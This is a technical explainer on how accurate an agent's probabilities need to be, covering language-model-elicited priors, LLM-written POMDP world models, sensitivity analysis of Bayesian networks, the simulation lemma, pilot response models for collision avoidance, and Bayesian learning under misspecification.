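Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) found a more modest benefit in *OpenEstimate*. They asked six language models about 178 statistics on health, jobs and company finance, and the resulting priors were about as informative as five observations. When each was combined with the same five observations, the prior from one model, o4-mini, beat a nearly flat prior on about 70% of questions. With 30 observations, that figure rose to 82% on finance questions but fell to 50% on health questions, where o4-mini's prior no longer made any difference.

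### A stricter comparison

Both studies compared language models with priors that contain almost no information, but statisticians have better options. Empirical Bayes, for example, centres the prior for every coefficient on zero but uses the data to estimate how far from zero the coefficients typically lie. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) compared the best of several such methods with priors from Claude Opus 4.7, a frontier model, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller and cheaper one. The table gives the typical prediction error (root-mean-square error) after 20 observations, averaged over 100 random splits of the data.

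| Data | Standard normal prior | Best classical prior | Language-model prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York house sales, 2026 | 1.125 | 1.074 | 1.011 |
| Diabetes progression | 0.972 | 0.852 | 0.846 |
| California housing, partly simulated | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0.691 |
| California housing, real | 2.193 | 1.726 | 2.162 |

Zou and Liu count a clear benefit from language-model priors on one of the four data sets, a marginal benefit on two and harm on the fourth. The clear benefit was on the New York data, where the priors came from Gemini; the others came from Claude. Error there fell by 5.8%, but the advantage shrank to 2.2% with 50 observations and disappeared by 100. On the diabetes data, the language-model prior had a 13% lower error than the standard normal prior but less than 1% lower than the best classical one, so most of its apparent benefit came from comparing it with a weak prior.

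The harm on the real California data depends on how one measures error. A few extreme houses account for most of the average error, but on houses within the range of the training data, Claude's prior did better than any classical prior. A designer who cares about rare, large errors would still prefer the classical method.

### Do the models understand the variables?

A language model may have seen tutorials that analyse these data sets. In one of several checks for this, Zou and Liu replaced the variables' names with labels such as "feature_1" and removed the descriptions. Claude then returned a standard normal prior every time, and Gemini returned means at or near zero. The benefit therefore depends on the names, but this could reflect either understanding of the variables or memory of the tutorials.

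The New York data were a better test because they cover 1,434 sales between 20 May and 30 June 2026, after the models' training data ended, so Gemini could not have memorised them. It could still have remembered how house prices usually behave. In another test on these sales, the researchers gave the columns neutral names and attached the true descriptions to the wrong columns. Gemini's answers followed the descriptions in all 20 shuffles, and a prior built from shuffled descriptions gave predictions 10% worse than a standard normal prior.

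In a third test, the researchers generated data from formulas, including one for the pressure drop in a pipe, and described the setting to Gemini without giving it the formula. Gemini gave every relevant coefficient the right sign and every irrelevant variable a mean of exactly zero, but the magnitudes were inaccurate. A cautious user might therefore trust such models more on which variables matter, and in which direction, than on how large their effects are.

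### Why averaging many answers adds little

Averaging 20 independent estimates would cut the expected squared error by 95%, but language models' answers are far from independent. Zou and Liu found that the errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, rephrased prompts and models from two companies.

If each answer has an error variance v, and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of K answers has error variance

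v × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K).

With ρ = 0.95 and K = 20, the variance of the average is 0.9525v, less than 5% below the variance of a single answer. Averaging also didn't bring the prior means closer to the true coefficients on the partly simulated California data, where the distance was 1.15 with one answer and 1.16 with 20.

Treating the answers as independent is worse than averaging them. A designer who assumes independence multiplies the 20 distributions together (logarithmic pooling with full weight on every answer) and gets a variance of v/20. In the example, a 90% interval from this pool would contain the truth only about 29% of the time. In the audit, coverage of such intervals on the diabetes data fell from 76% with one answer to 10% with 20. AutoElicit's mixture avoids this false confidence because its spread doesn't shrink as answers accumulate, but its centre is no more accurate.

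Much of the shared error arose because the language models' estimates tended to reflect each variable's overall relationship with the outcome, while the regression needed its effect with the other variables held fixed. For example, homes with more bedrooms usually sell for more, partly because they are larger, but among homes with the same floor area, an extra bedroom may add little to the price or even lower it. On the California data, this mismatch accounted for 97% of the squared error, and explicitly asking for the effect with other variables held fixed barely helped. Zou and Liu did not compare two frontier models with each other, so the errors of the strongest models may be less alike.

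### Stated intervals are too narrow

A prior with a wrong mean does less harm if its standard deviation is large enough to reflect the likely error. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, for estimates and 95% intervals on 400 questions, such as what percentage of Germans are extremely conscientious. The intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. If the errors followed a bell curve centred on zero, the best intervals would have to be 3.4 times as wide to contain the true value 95% of the time, and the worst 17 times as wide.

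Larger models did better. Claude Opus 4.5 covered 43% of the true values, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 covered under 10%. Longer reasoning did not consistently help, and in a small trial web search made two of the more accurate models worse. *CausalDS* (2026), a later test of data-analysis agents, also found that every model's 95% intervals fell short of 95% coverage. Requesting a higher confidence level does not reliably fix this, because coverage often stops rising well below the requested level (*LLMs are Overconfident*, 2025).

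Hobor and colleagues corrected the intervals with conformal prediction, which uses questions with known answers to work out how much wider the intervals should be. The analyst divides each error by the width of the stated interval and finds the value that about 95% of these ratios fall below. If that value is 2, an interval from 20 to 30 around an estimate of 25 widens to 5 to 45. This brought coverage close to 95% in most cases. The correction assumes that new questions resemble the old ones, and it doesn't make the estimates more accurate. On one set of health questions, the models' median estimate was 18% when the true median was 40%.

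### How long an inaccurate prior helps

An inaccurate prior can still be better than none when data are scarce. Zou and Liu give a formula for the point at which it stops helping. Let δ be the error in the prior mean, τ² the prior variance, σ² the noise variance and n the number of observations, and assume that the inputs are uncorrelated. The updated estimate is a weighted average of the data's estimate and the prior mean. The data get the weight w = nτ² / (σ² + nτ²), so the expected squared error is

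(1 − w)²δ² + w²σ²/n.

The first term is the error left over from the prior, and the second is the noise in the data. An estimate from the data alone has an expected squared error of σ²/n. Substituting for w and simplifying shows that the prior helps as long as

n(δ² − 2τ²) < σ².

If the noise variance is 1, the prior variance is 0.1 and the prior mean is off by 0.6, the limit is 1 / (0.36 − 0.2) = 6.25, so the prior helps up to about six observations.

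| Observations | Expected squared error with the prior | With the data alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.264 | 0.500 |
| 6 | 0.164 | 0.167 |
| 7 | 0.149 | 0.143 |
| 20 | 0.062 | 0.050 |

If the error in the mean were below about 0.45, δ² would be less than 2τ² and the prior would help at any sample size. An overconfident prior helps for fewer observations. With the same error of 0.6 but a stated variance of 0.01, it stops helping after two.

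### Letting the data set the prior's weight

The designer doesn't know δ, but the data contain some information about it. Zou and Liu keep the language model's means, discard its standard deviations and choose the prior variance that makes the observed data most probable. With uncorrelated inputs, the result is

τ² = (average squared gap between the prior means and the data's estimates) − σ²/n,

or zero if this is negative. The subtracted term is the gap that noise alone would produce. With 20 observations and a noise variance of 1, it is 0.05. If the average squared gap is 0.15, τ² is 0.10 and the data get two-thirds of the weight. If the gap is 0.41, the data get 88%.

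One test used a task with randomly chosen coefficients, so the language model's knowledge was bound to mislead. After 20 observations, using the model's prior as stated raised the log loss by 0.095 compared with a standard normal prior. Estimating the prior's variance from the data reduced this increase to 0.023. A mixture of the language model's prior and a broad prior centred on zero, weighted by how probable each makes the data, reduced it to 0.010. However, on the three data sets where the language model's means were useful, using its stated standard deviations gave errors 0.5% to 2.5% lower than estimating the variance from the data.

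Zou and Liu then ran a larger test on 18 public data sets, selected by rules written in advance. With 20 observations, the language-model prior beat the best classical prior on six, by 1.7% to 7.4%. It made little difference on eight and did worse on four, by 9% to 57%. Two of those four contained artificial data that didn't match their descriptions. On another of the four, about air quality, estimating the variance from the data reduced the gap from 17.5% to 4.3%. The mixture was never more than 7.5% worse than the best option. All 18 priors came from the smaller Gemini model, so a frontier model might do better.

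### Language models that write the whole model

A regression has a fixed form, but an agent also needs a model of what its actions do and what its sensors report. The designers of the handwashing assistant COACH took over six months to write such a model by hand. In *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation*, Curtis, Tang and colleagues (2025) have a language model write such models instead, as four short programs for the starting state, the transitions, the observations and the rewards. Their system, POMDP Coder, receives ten demonstrations and a list of the variables in the state. It tests each program on the recorded events and has the language model repair the failures.

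The test measures coverage, which is the share of recorded events to which the program gives a probability above zero. In the tiger problem, a program with a listening accuracy of 0.85 and one with 0.65 both allow either sound, so both have full coverage. As the first section showed, the two accuracies can require opposite actions. Curtis and colleagues acknowledge that coverage favours distributions that are too broad, but they used the method on a real robot searching for an apple. The robot learned from the demonstrations which kind of furniture the apple was always on, and it searched more efficiently than a robot that considered every place equally likely.

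POMDP Coder also has to see the hidden states after each episode, which is often impossible outside a simulator. Six, Panse and colleagues (2026), in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, remove this requirement. Their system, Pinductor, works as follows:

1. The language model receives a description of the task, some recorded episodes (ten in most tests) and the format for states, actions and observations. It writes the four programs.
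2. Pinductor draws a set of possible starting states from the first program and uses the others to simulate what the agent should have seen after each recorded action.
3. It compares each prediction with the actual observation. States that predicted it well get more weight, which gives a belief state, and the average mismatch under these beliefs gives the model's score.
4. The language model receives the score, examples of failures and situations in which earlier versions disagreed, and writes several revisions. Pinductor usually revises high-scoring versions, but sometimes tries neglected ones.
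5. A planner acts on one of the best versions. After each episode, Pinductor adds the new observations to its records and repeats the process.

The language model's observation programs usually predict a single outcome with certainty, so the agent replaces observation probabilities with weights based on how well each simulated state matches what it observes. In the grid worlds that made up most of the tests, a simulated state that gets all eight visible squares right has a weight of 1, and one that gets seven right has a weight of (7/8)¹⁵, or about 0.13. The researchers chose how sharply the weight falls with each error for each group of tasks, so they still decided how much the agent trusts its sensors.

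### Results on small games

The researchers tested Pinductor on five grid worlds, a block-stacking task and Minesweeper, using the language model Qwen 3.6 Plus. The table gives the percentage of episodes won. DreamerV3, a neural network that learns its own world model, had the same demonstrations as Pinductor and POMDP Coder, but 1,000 practice episodes instead of three. The last column gives the results for Pinductor's planner with a correct, hand-written model.

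| Task | Pinductor | POMDP Coder | DreamerV3 | Correct model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 100 | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| Goal in a random corner | 83 | 80 | 97 | 93 |
| Gap in a wall of lava | 83 | 90 | 39 | 90 |
| Key and locked door | 53 | 70 | 87 | 100 |
| Four rooms | 80 | 60 | 91 | 80 |
| Block stacking | 60 | 100 | 75 | 97 |
| Easy Minesweeper | 67 | 67 | 20 | 60 |

Pinductor's figures come from 30 episodes per task, so small differences mean little. It did about as well as POMDP Coder on the grid worlds despite having less information, but much worse on block stacking. On harder versions of Minesweeper, even an agent using the correct model won at most 3% of games, which suggests that the planner and the belief tracking were the obstacle.

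An agent using the language model's first attempt won 8% of the lava episodes, compared with 83% after testing and revision. Pinductor also depends on prior knowledge, as the regression priors did. Without a description of the task, its average reward on the lava task fell from 0.59 to zero. In early trials on balancing a pole, a task with continuous measurements, some programs had the right kind of equations, but both Pinductor and POMDP Coder did poorly because they had trouble fitting the numbers.

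Other researchers are trying similar methods on more varied games. *Mind-Studio* (2026) builds runnable world models for partially observable games with moving enemies and random obstacles.

### A harmless error and a fatal one

Because Pinductor's models are programs, the researchers could compare them with the true rules in every possible state. In five of the ten runs on the lava task, the final model treated lava as impossible to enter, when entering it actually ends the episode. Both rules give the agent a reason to walk around lava, and agents with the wrong model earned nearly as much reward as those with the correct one (0.46 compared with 0.51).

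In block stacking, a gripper moves along three columns and stops at either end. None of the 780 demonstration steps showed it pushing against an end. In some programs, moving left from the first column took the gripper to the third. The planner chose this apparent shortcut over the two moves actually needed, and the gripper stayed where it was. Agents with this error spent 38% of their actions on moves that changed nothing, compared with 6% for those with a correct model, and failed in all 11 of their episodes. Practice didn't reliably correct the mistake. In three runs, an initially correct model acquired the error during revision, and only one run recovered.

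## How accurate do the probabilities have to be?

An inaccurate probability does harm when it changes what the agent does. In the tiger problem, an agent that assumes a listening accuracy of 85% opens the right-hand door after two sounds from the left, and expects a payoff of about +6.7. If the true accuracy is 70%, the probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.845, not 0.97, and the expected payoff from opening the door is about −7.1. The agent should have waited for a third sound from the left, which would have raised the correct probability to 0.93 and the expected payoff to +2.0.

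A smaller error would have done no harm. If the alternative is to do nothing, opening the right-hand door is worthwhile when the odds that the tiger is on the left exceed 10 to 1. Each sound from the left multiplies those odds by a/(1 − a), where a is the microphone's accuracy. Two sounds are enough if a is above 0.76, and one is enough only if a is above 0.91. If the true accuracy is between those figures, an agent that assumes 0.85 acts as it would with the correct number, so a designer who is sure that the accuracy lies in that range doesn't need to measure it more precisely.

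### How one number affects the answer

Bayesian networks have too many entries for designers to work out such ranges by inspection. They use a one-way sensitivity analysis, which varies one table entry, keeps the rest of the network fixed and records how an output changes. If x is the entry, the output always has the form

f(x) = (ax + b) / (cx + d).

This follows from Bayes' rule. The output is the probability of the hypothesis and the evidence together, divided by the probability of the evidence. Both probabilities are sums of products of table entries, and no product contains x more than once, so both are straight-line functions of x. An analyst can therefore find the whole curve by running the network with three values of x.

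Coupé, van der Gaag and Habbema (2000), in *Sensitivity analysis*, illustrate this with a small fictitious network about cancer patients. The cancer has spread in 20% of patients. The probability of a brain tumour is 0.20 if it has spread and 0.05 if it has not. Severe headaches have a probability of 0.80 with a brain tumour and 0.60 without one. Let x be the probability of a brain tumour when the cancer has not spread. Then:

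P(tumour) = 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8x = 0.04 + 0.8x

P(tumour and headaches) = 0.8 × (0.04 + 0.8x) = 0.032 + 0.64x

P(headaches) = 0.6 + 0.2 × (0.04 + 0.8x) = 0.608 + 0.16x

Dividing the second line by the third and simplifying gives

P(tumour | headaches) = (4x + 0.20) / (x + 3.80).

With the original estimate of 0.05, a patient with headaches has about a 10% chance of a brain tumour. Coupé and colleagues also give a plausible range for every entry, which shows how much each entry could change that 10%.

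| Entry | Estimate | Plausible range | Resulting probability of a tumour, given headaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour if the cancer has not spread | 0.05 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.05 to 0.30 |
| Tumour if the cancer has spread | 0.20 | 0.05 to 0.50 | 0.07 to 0.18 |
| Cancer has spread | 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.35 | 0.08 to 0.13 |
| Headaches without a tumour | 0.60 | 0.45 to 0.70 | 0.13 to 0.09 |
| Headaches with a tumour | 0.80 | 0.65 to 0.90 | 0.09 to 0.12 |

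A designer with time to improve only one of the five numbers should choose the first. If doctors would order a brain scan only when the probability of a tumour is above 50%, none of the numbers would need more work, because no single error within these ranges could change the decision.

Coupé and colleagues turn this into a procedure for building networks. Experts first give quick estimates with wide ranges. The designer runs the analysis, finds the entries with large effects, and checks which of them a better source could improve at a reasonable cost. The experts then spend their time on those entries, and the designer repeats the analysis. In a patient-monitoring network with 571 entries, only 54 could affect the output once the designer had entered a typical patient's data. Finding their curves took 162 runs of the network, compared with 6,281 for trying eleven values of every entry.

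Varying one entry at a time can miss errors that matter only in combination. An analyst can vary two entries together, but the results for three or more are hard to interpret.

### Small errors that change a diagnosis

In *Analysing Sensitivity Data from Probabilistic Networks*, Van der Gaag and Renooij (2001) applied the method to the staging part of the Dutch oesophageal cancer network, which by then had 932 probabilities. They repeated the analysis for each of the 156 patients on record, and for some patients as many as 826 of the probabilities affected the result.

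Because doctors would use the most probable stage, the researchers also calculated how far each entry could move before that stage changed. For one patient, one probability about a lung scan could take any value from 0 to 1 without changing the stage. For another, the network gave a probability of 0.05 that a scan would wrongly show cancer in the space between the lungs. Lowering that figure by just over 0.002, a smaller difference than any expert can estimate, changed the most probable stage and might have changed the treatment.

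The slopes of the curves imply that the probabilities of the two leading stages differed by less than one percentage point. A doctor comparing treatments by expected utility would therefore have got almost the same values after the correction. The danger comes from a system that reports only the most probable stage, because the doctor cannot see that another was almost as probable.

### Adding noise to every number

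Real networks contain many errors, so researchers have also tested the effect of changing all the probabilities together. Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues did this with networks for medical diagnosis in *The sensitivity of belief networks to imprecise probabilities* (1996). Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues describe the experiment and try to explain its result in *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?* (1996).

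The team used three networks for liver and bile diseases, with 42, 146 and 245 variables. They treated the original probabilities as correct and used them to generate test patients. They then converted each probability p to its log-odds, log₁₀[p/(1 − p)], added a random number and converted the result back to a probability. At the lowest noise level they tested, a standard deviation of 1, a typical error multiplies or divides the odds by ten, so a probability of 0.8 might become 0.98 or 0.29.

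Even with so much noise, the average probability the networks gave to the correct diagnosis fell only modestly. One reason is that when a patient has many test results, the probability of a disease is usually close to 0 or 1, and noise barely changes it. Henrion and colleagues concluded that designers should worry more about including the right diseases, symptoms and connections than about precise numbers.

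Another reason is that the team measured performance by the average probability a network gave to the truth. Suppose a disease has a true probability of 0.7, given a patient's symptoms. A network that always reports 0.7 gives the truth an average probability of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. A noisy network that reports 1 half the time and 0.4 the other half also averages 0.58, because its errors cancel. But if doctors treat only patients whose reported probability is above one half, those using the noisy network will leave half of these patients untreated. The Brier score does distinguish the two networks, giving the noisy one an average penalty of 0.30 and the accurate one 0.21. Henrion and colleagues acknowledge that their measure, unlike the Brier score, is not a proper scoring rule. They also warn that networks may be more sensitive to errors if they are used for prediction or do not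 rely on noisy-OR.

Later researchers found Bayesian networks less robust to errors in their probabilities. Kipersztok and Wang (2001), in *Another look at sensitivity of Bayesian networks to imprecise probabilities*, tested three networks for diagnosing faults in aircraft and found some more sensitive than earlier work had suggested. Onisko and Druzdzel (2024), in *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Noise in Their Parameters*, repeated the original experiment on Hepar II, a network of 70 variables for diagnosing liver disease. The average probability of the correct disease rose slightly with more noise, but for individual patients the noise changed which disease the network ranked as most probable.

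They then counted correct diagnoses in eight medical networks, using real patient records. Accuracy fell as noise increased, but noise with a standard deviation below about 0.2 had little effect. At 0.2, a typical error changes a probability of 0.5 to about 0.39 or 0.61.

Onisko and Druzdzel also simulated biased experts. Overconfidence, which pushed probabilities towards 0 and 1, did the least harm, and underconfidence did the most. But the test considered only which diagnosis was most probable, and overconfidence can still harm an agent that acts. An agent in the tiger problem that overestimates its microphone's accuracy would pass such a test, because it always picks the door more likely to be safe, but it loses because it opens the door too soon.

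### Why probabilities near zero need more care

When evidence E arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a hypothesis H by P(E | H) / P(E | not H). The same absolute error in the denominator distorts the odds far more when the correct value is near zero, because the relative error is larger. If the designer enters 0.01 instead of 0.02, the odds are twice as high as they should be. If the designer enters 0.49 instead of 0.50, the odds are only about 2% too high.

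Chan and Darwiche (2002), in *When do Numbers Really Matter?*, give an example from a network about fire alarms. When someone reports that people are leaving a building but there is no smoke, the network gives a probability of 0.50 that someone has tampered with the alarm. Lowering the probability of a false report from 0.01 to 0.0047 raises this to 0.65. They also proved that if a designer changes the odds of one entry for a yes-or-no variable by some factor, the odds of any answer change by at most that factor. In the fire alarm example, the odds of a false report fall by a factor of 2.1, and the odds of tampering rise by a factor of about 1.9.

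The limit does not bound the error from an entry of exactly zero, because changing zero to any positive number multiplies the odds by infinity. An earlier paper by Onisko and Druzdzel, *Impact of Quality of Bayesian Network Parameters on Accuracy*, measured how much such zeros matter by rounding Hepar II's probabilities.

| Rounding | Correct diagnoses with zeros left in | Correct diagnoses with zeros replaced by tiny values |
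|---|---|---|
| To the nearest 0.01 | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| To the nearest 0.1 | 29.5% | 58.2% |
| To 0, 0.5 or 1 | 10.0% | 51.5% |
| To 0 or 1 | 16.1% | 47.9% |

Rounding the probabilities to the nearest tenth halved the network's accuracy, almost entirely because 19% of them became zero. One unexpected symptom could then permanently rule out the correct disease. Replacing these zeros with a value such as 0.001 restored nearly all the lost accuracy.

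Changing a correct probability of zero can also do harm. Pathfinder was a network for diagnosing 63 diseases of the lymph system. In 1990, its testers added noise with a standard deviation of 0.025 to every conditional probability, and correct diagnoses fell from 98.3% to 78.0%. Ng and Abramson (1991), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder*, called this design a mistake, because it had altered probabilities of 0 and 1 that expressed certainty. They repeated the test with noise in the log-odds, which left 0 and 1 unchanged and changed nearby values only slightly. The network still got 96.3% right when the noise typically changed a probability of 0.5 by the same 0.025. A designer should therefore reserve zero for what is impossible and give everything else at least a small probability.

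### Errors that build up over time

A diagnostic network gives one answer, but an agent that takes many steps can go further wrong with each of them. The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, limits how much. It applies to an agent that can see the state of the world, and uses these quantities:

- R, the largest reward available at any step, where the smallest is zero;
- γ, the discount factor, which makes a reward one step later worth γ times as much;
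- ε, the largest error in the transition model, meaning the most by which it can misjudge the probability of any set of next states;
- εᵣ, the largest error in the reward model.

The value of a plan is its expected total of discounted rewards. Let Δ be the largest gap, in any state, between a plan's value in the model and its value in the real world. The gap has three sources. The immediate reward may be wrong by εᵣ. The model may send the agent to the wrong next state, which matters by at most γεR/(1 − γ), because no future is worth more than R/(1 − γ). And the value of the next state may itself be wrong, by up to γΔ. Therefore

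Δ ≤ εᵣ + γεR/(1 − γ) + γΔ,

which rearranges to

Δ ≤ εᵣ/(1 − γ) + γεR/(1 − γ)².

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps that the agent takes into account. As *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out, the effect of transition errors grows with the square of this horizon, while the effect of reward errors grows only in proportion to it. The table shows the bound for a transition error of 0.01, a maximum reward of 1 and no reward error.

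| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Largest possible value | Bound on the error in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 steps | 2 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 10 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 100 | 99 |

If a model misjudges the value of each plan by at most Δ, an agent that chooses the plan with the highest value in the model can lose up to 2Δ. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) uses the standard argument for this bound. The model may undervalue the best plan by Δ and overvalue another by Δ, so the agent may choose a plan that is up to 2Δ worse in reality.

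With a horizon of 100 steps, the lemma guarantees almost nothing. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, proved a tighter bound. If the model and the world differ by at most ε at each step, the probability that they have diverged by step t is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ, which can never exceed 1. Adding up the reward that could be lost at each step lowers the bound in the last row from 99 to about 50. That is still half of the total reward the agent could earn, and no analysis can lower the bound further without more assumptions.

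In the worst case, one unexpected step ends all future reward, as when a robot falls down a staircase. Many errors are much less serious because the agent can observe what happened and correct its course. The lemma also uses the largest error in any state, including states that the agent never visits. The survey describes another version that uses the average error on the data from which the agent learned its model. This version adds a penalty for how much the agent's current behavior differs from the behavior that produced the data, because the model may be poor in unfamiliar situations.

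### When pilots do not respond

Designers can measure the loss directly by planning with one model and testing in another. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer (2011), in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, did this with an early version of the collision-avoidance logic behind ACAS X. They calculated three tables of advice, each based on a different assumption about pilots:

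- The pilot always responds.
- The pilot starts to follow a first advisory with probability 1/6 each second. If the advice changes, the pilot responds with probability 1/4 each second and ignores all advice until then.
- The probabilities of responding are the same, but a pilot who is already following an advisory may continue with it after the advice changes.

They tested each table and the existing system, TCAS, on half a million simulated encounters with each kind of pilot. The results below are the numbers of near mid-air collisions per 100,000 encounters.

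| Advice designed for | Pilot always responds | Pilot may ignore advice | Pilot may continue with old advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pilot who always responds | 5.8 | 14.0 | 9.3 |
| A pilot who may ignore advice | 5.9 | 7.2 | 6.5 |
| A pilot who may continue with old advice | 7.3 | 7.9 | 6.7 |
| TCAS | 11.3 | 26.9 | 20.6 |

Advice designed for a perfectly reliable pilot was excellent when the pilot was reliable, but its collision risk rose by 142% and 61% in the two tests with less reliable pilots. Advice designed for a pilot who may ignore it did about as well with the reliable pilot, and kept the risk between 5.9 and 7.2 in all three tests. It achieved this by averaging over the pilot's possible responses rather than planning for the worst one. But it issued alerts more often, in 12.9% of encounters compared with 11.5%.

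The designers chose the probabilities of 1/6 and 1/4 themselves, and their rough model of unreliable pilots worked much better in tests than a model with no uncertainty. But they also invented the pilots in those tests, and real pilots respond less often. Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, examined 80,955 radar recordings in which TCAS's first instruction to the pilot was to climb or descend. Pilots complied within 15 seconds in 56% of them, whereas a pilot with a 1/6 chance of responding each second would have started to respond in that time in about 94%. Ignoring the instruction was often safe, because many pilots could see the other aircraft or were approaching parallel runways.

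Compliance fell to 29% when the advice would have reversed the aircraft's climb or descent. Londner and Moss simulated dangerous encounters and found that using one average response rate made TCAS look safer than it was, because the pilots least likely to respond tended to be in the encounters with the highest risk of collision.

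## What happens when the truth lies outside the agent's model?

Evidence gradually corrects a poor prior as long as the agent's hypothesis space contains the true process. If the true process is missing, evidence can make the agent more and more certain of something false.

### The closest wrong hypothesis

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and an agent considers only two hypotheses: that it lands heads 30% of the time, or 80%. The agent starts by giving each a probability of 0.5. In 100 typical tosses it sees 60 heads and 40 tails, which gives these odds in favour of 80%:

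(0.8 / 0.3)⁶⁰ × (0.2 / 0.7)⁴⁰ ≈ 6,200.

Someone now offers a bet that costs 7 dollars and pays 10 if the next toss is heads. The agent accepts because it thinks the bet is worth 8 dollars. The bet is worth 6, so the agent loses an average of 1 dollar per bet. More tosses make the agent more confident, and after 200 the odds are about 39 million to 1.

The agent ends up at 80% because that hypothesis has the smaller Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the truth. For a true distribution p and a hypothesis q, the divergence is

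D(p‖q) = Σₓ p(x) × ln[p(x) / q(x)].

This is the average, over what really happens, of the logarithm of how much more probable the truth makes each observation than the hypothesis does. For the coin:

80%: 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.2) ≈ 0.105

30%: 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.3) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.7) ≈ 0.192

The difference is 0.087 per toss, so n typical tosses multiply the odds by about e^(0.087n). A hypothesis that gives zero probability to something that happens has an infinite divergence.

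The statistician R. H. Berk proved the general result in 1966. Under certain technical conditions, a Bayesian learner with a misspecified model comes to believe the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. If two hypotheses tie, the learner may never settle on one. These two hypotheses would tie if the coin landed heads about 56.1% of the time, and the agent could then swing between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other.

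The closest hypothesis in this sense best predicts the data under log loss, but it may be a poor guide to a particular decision. If the agent had settled on 30%, the worse fit, it would have valued the bet at 3 dollars and declined it, but it would have lost money on other bets, such as one that costs 6 dollars and pays 10 for tails.

The agent's stated uncertainty also becomes unreliable. Jewson explains that the posterior of a misspecified model still narrows around the closest parameter value, but its width no longer matches how much the estimate would vary between data sets. A 95% interval may therefore contain even that closest value much less than 95% of the time.

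### Giving each observation less weight

Generalised Bayesian updating tries to reduce this overconfidence by raising the likelihood to a power w, called the learning rate:

P(H | E) ∝ P(H) × P(E | H)^w

A rate of 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating, and a rate of 0 leaves the prior unchanged. In between, each observation counts for less than usual.

Suppose a fault in the tiger agent's microphone makes it record every sound twice. The agent treats two recordings of one sound from the left as independent, so its belief that the tiger is on the left rises to 0.97 and it opens the right-hand door. One sound justifies a belief of only 0.85, which is too low to open the door. With a learning rate of 0.5, each recording multiplies the odds by √(0.85/0.15), or about 2.4. The two recordings then give the correct belief of 0.85, and the agent keeps listening.

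A designer seldom knows the right learning rate so exactly. Jewson adds that a single rate generally can't correct the uncertainty about every parameter in a model.

Designers can also replace the log loss implicit in Bayes' rule. Log loss grows without limit as the probability the model gives an observation approaches zero, so a few unusual observations can dominate the update. If a robot makes nine journeys of 5 minutes and one of 60, a model with normally distributed noise and a nearly flat prior puts the typical journey at about 10.5 minutes. An update based on absolute error would favour 5 minutes. The designer also has to choose a scale for the new loss, because doubling the loss makes the agent more confident without changing which value fits best.

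### When Bayesian learning misses the best available model

Berk's theorem describes what eventually happens, which may take far more data than an agent will ever have. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, show this with ordinary linear regression. The learner predicts an outcome from a list of input variables and has to decide how many of them to use, up to 50 in one version and 100 in another. Only the first four matter:

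Y = 0.1 × (X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄) + noise.

When the noise always has the same variance, the learner's model is correct. In the misspecified version, the researchers toss a fair coin for each data point. On heads, they set all the inputs and the outcome to zero. On tails, they generate the point as before, but with twice the noise variance. The average noise variance is the same in both versions, but in the second the learner wrongly assumes that every point is equally noisy.

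Standard Bayesian learning did very well with the correct model, but with the misspecified one it favoured equations with far too many variables, made poor predictions and underestimated its errors. This happened even though the extra zeros lie exactly on the line that the learner should find. The correct four-variable equation was still available and was the closest option in KL divergence. The learner recovered only with very large samples, and it took longer with 100 possible variables than with 50.

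The failure occurs because a Bayesian learner predicts with a weighted average of many equations, which can fit the data better than any one of them. Complicated equations nearly agree when all the inputs are zero and disagree elsewhere, so their average gives a narrow prediction at zero and a wide one everywhere else. This resembles the real pattern of noise, which no single equation in the model can represent. The average therefore scores well on log loss, but its central predictions are poor.

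Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy, SafeBayes, chooses the learning rate from the data:

1. It tries 25 rates between 1 and 1/256.
2. For each rate, it goes through the data in order and computes a posterior from the points so far.
3. It scores that posterior on the next point by the average log loss of the individual hypotheses, instead of the log loss of their averaged prediction.
4. It chooses the rate with the lowest total.

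Suppose two equally weighted hypotheses assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the next observation. Their averaged prediction is 0.5, which has a log loss of 0.69, but the average of their individual losses is 1.20. These two losses would be equal if both hypotheses had assigned 0.5. SafeBayes therefore penalises a posterior that spreads its weight over hypotheses that disagree.

In the misspecified experiment, SafeBayes needed about twice as much data as it did with a correct model, which is about the best anyone could expect when half the points contain almost no information. It did slightly worse than standard Bayes when the model was correct. Grünwald and van Ommen describe their test as "evilly chosen" and say researchers need to study whether similar failures occur in real data.

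### How much the learning rate helps

*Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024) found that tuning the learning rate can improve predictions in small samples but makes no meaningful difference in moderate or large ones. With the coin, for example, a rate of 0.1 keeps the odds in favour of 80% down to 2.4 to 1 after 100 tosses. The agent's averaged prediction is then a 65% chance of heads, so it values the 7-dollar bet at about 6.50 and declines. After 1,000 tosses, the odds are back to 6,200 to 1 and the agent accepts, so the lower rate has only delayed the mistake.

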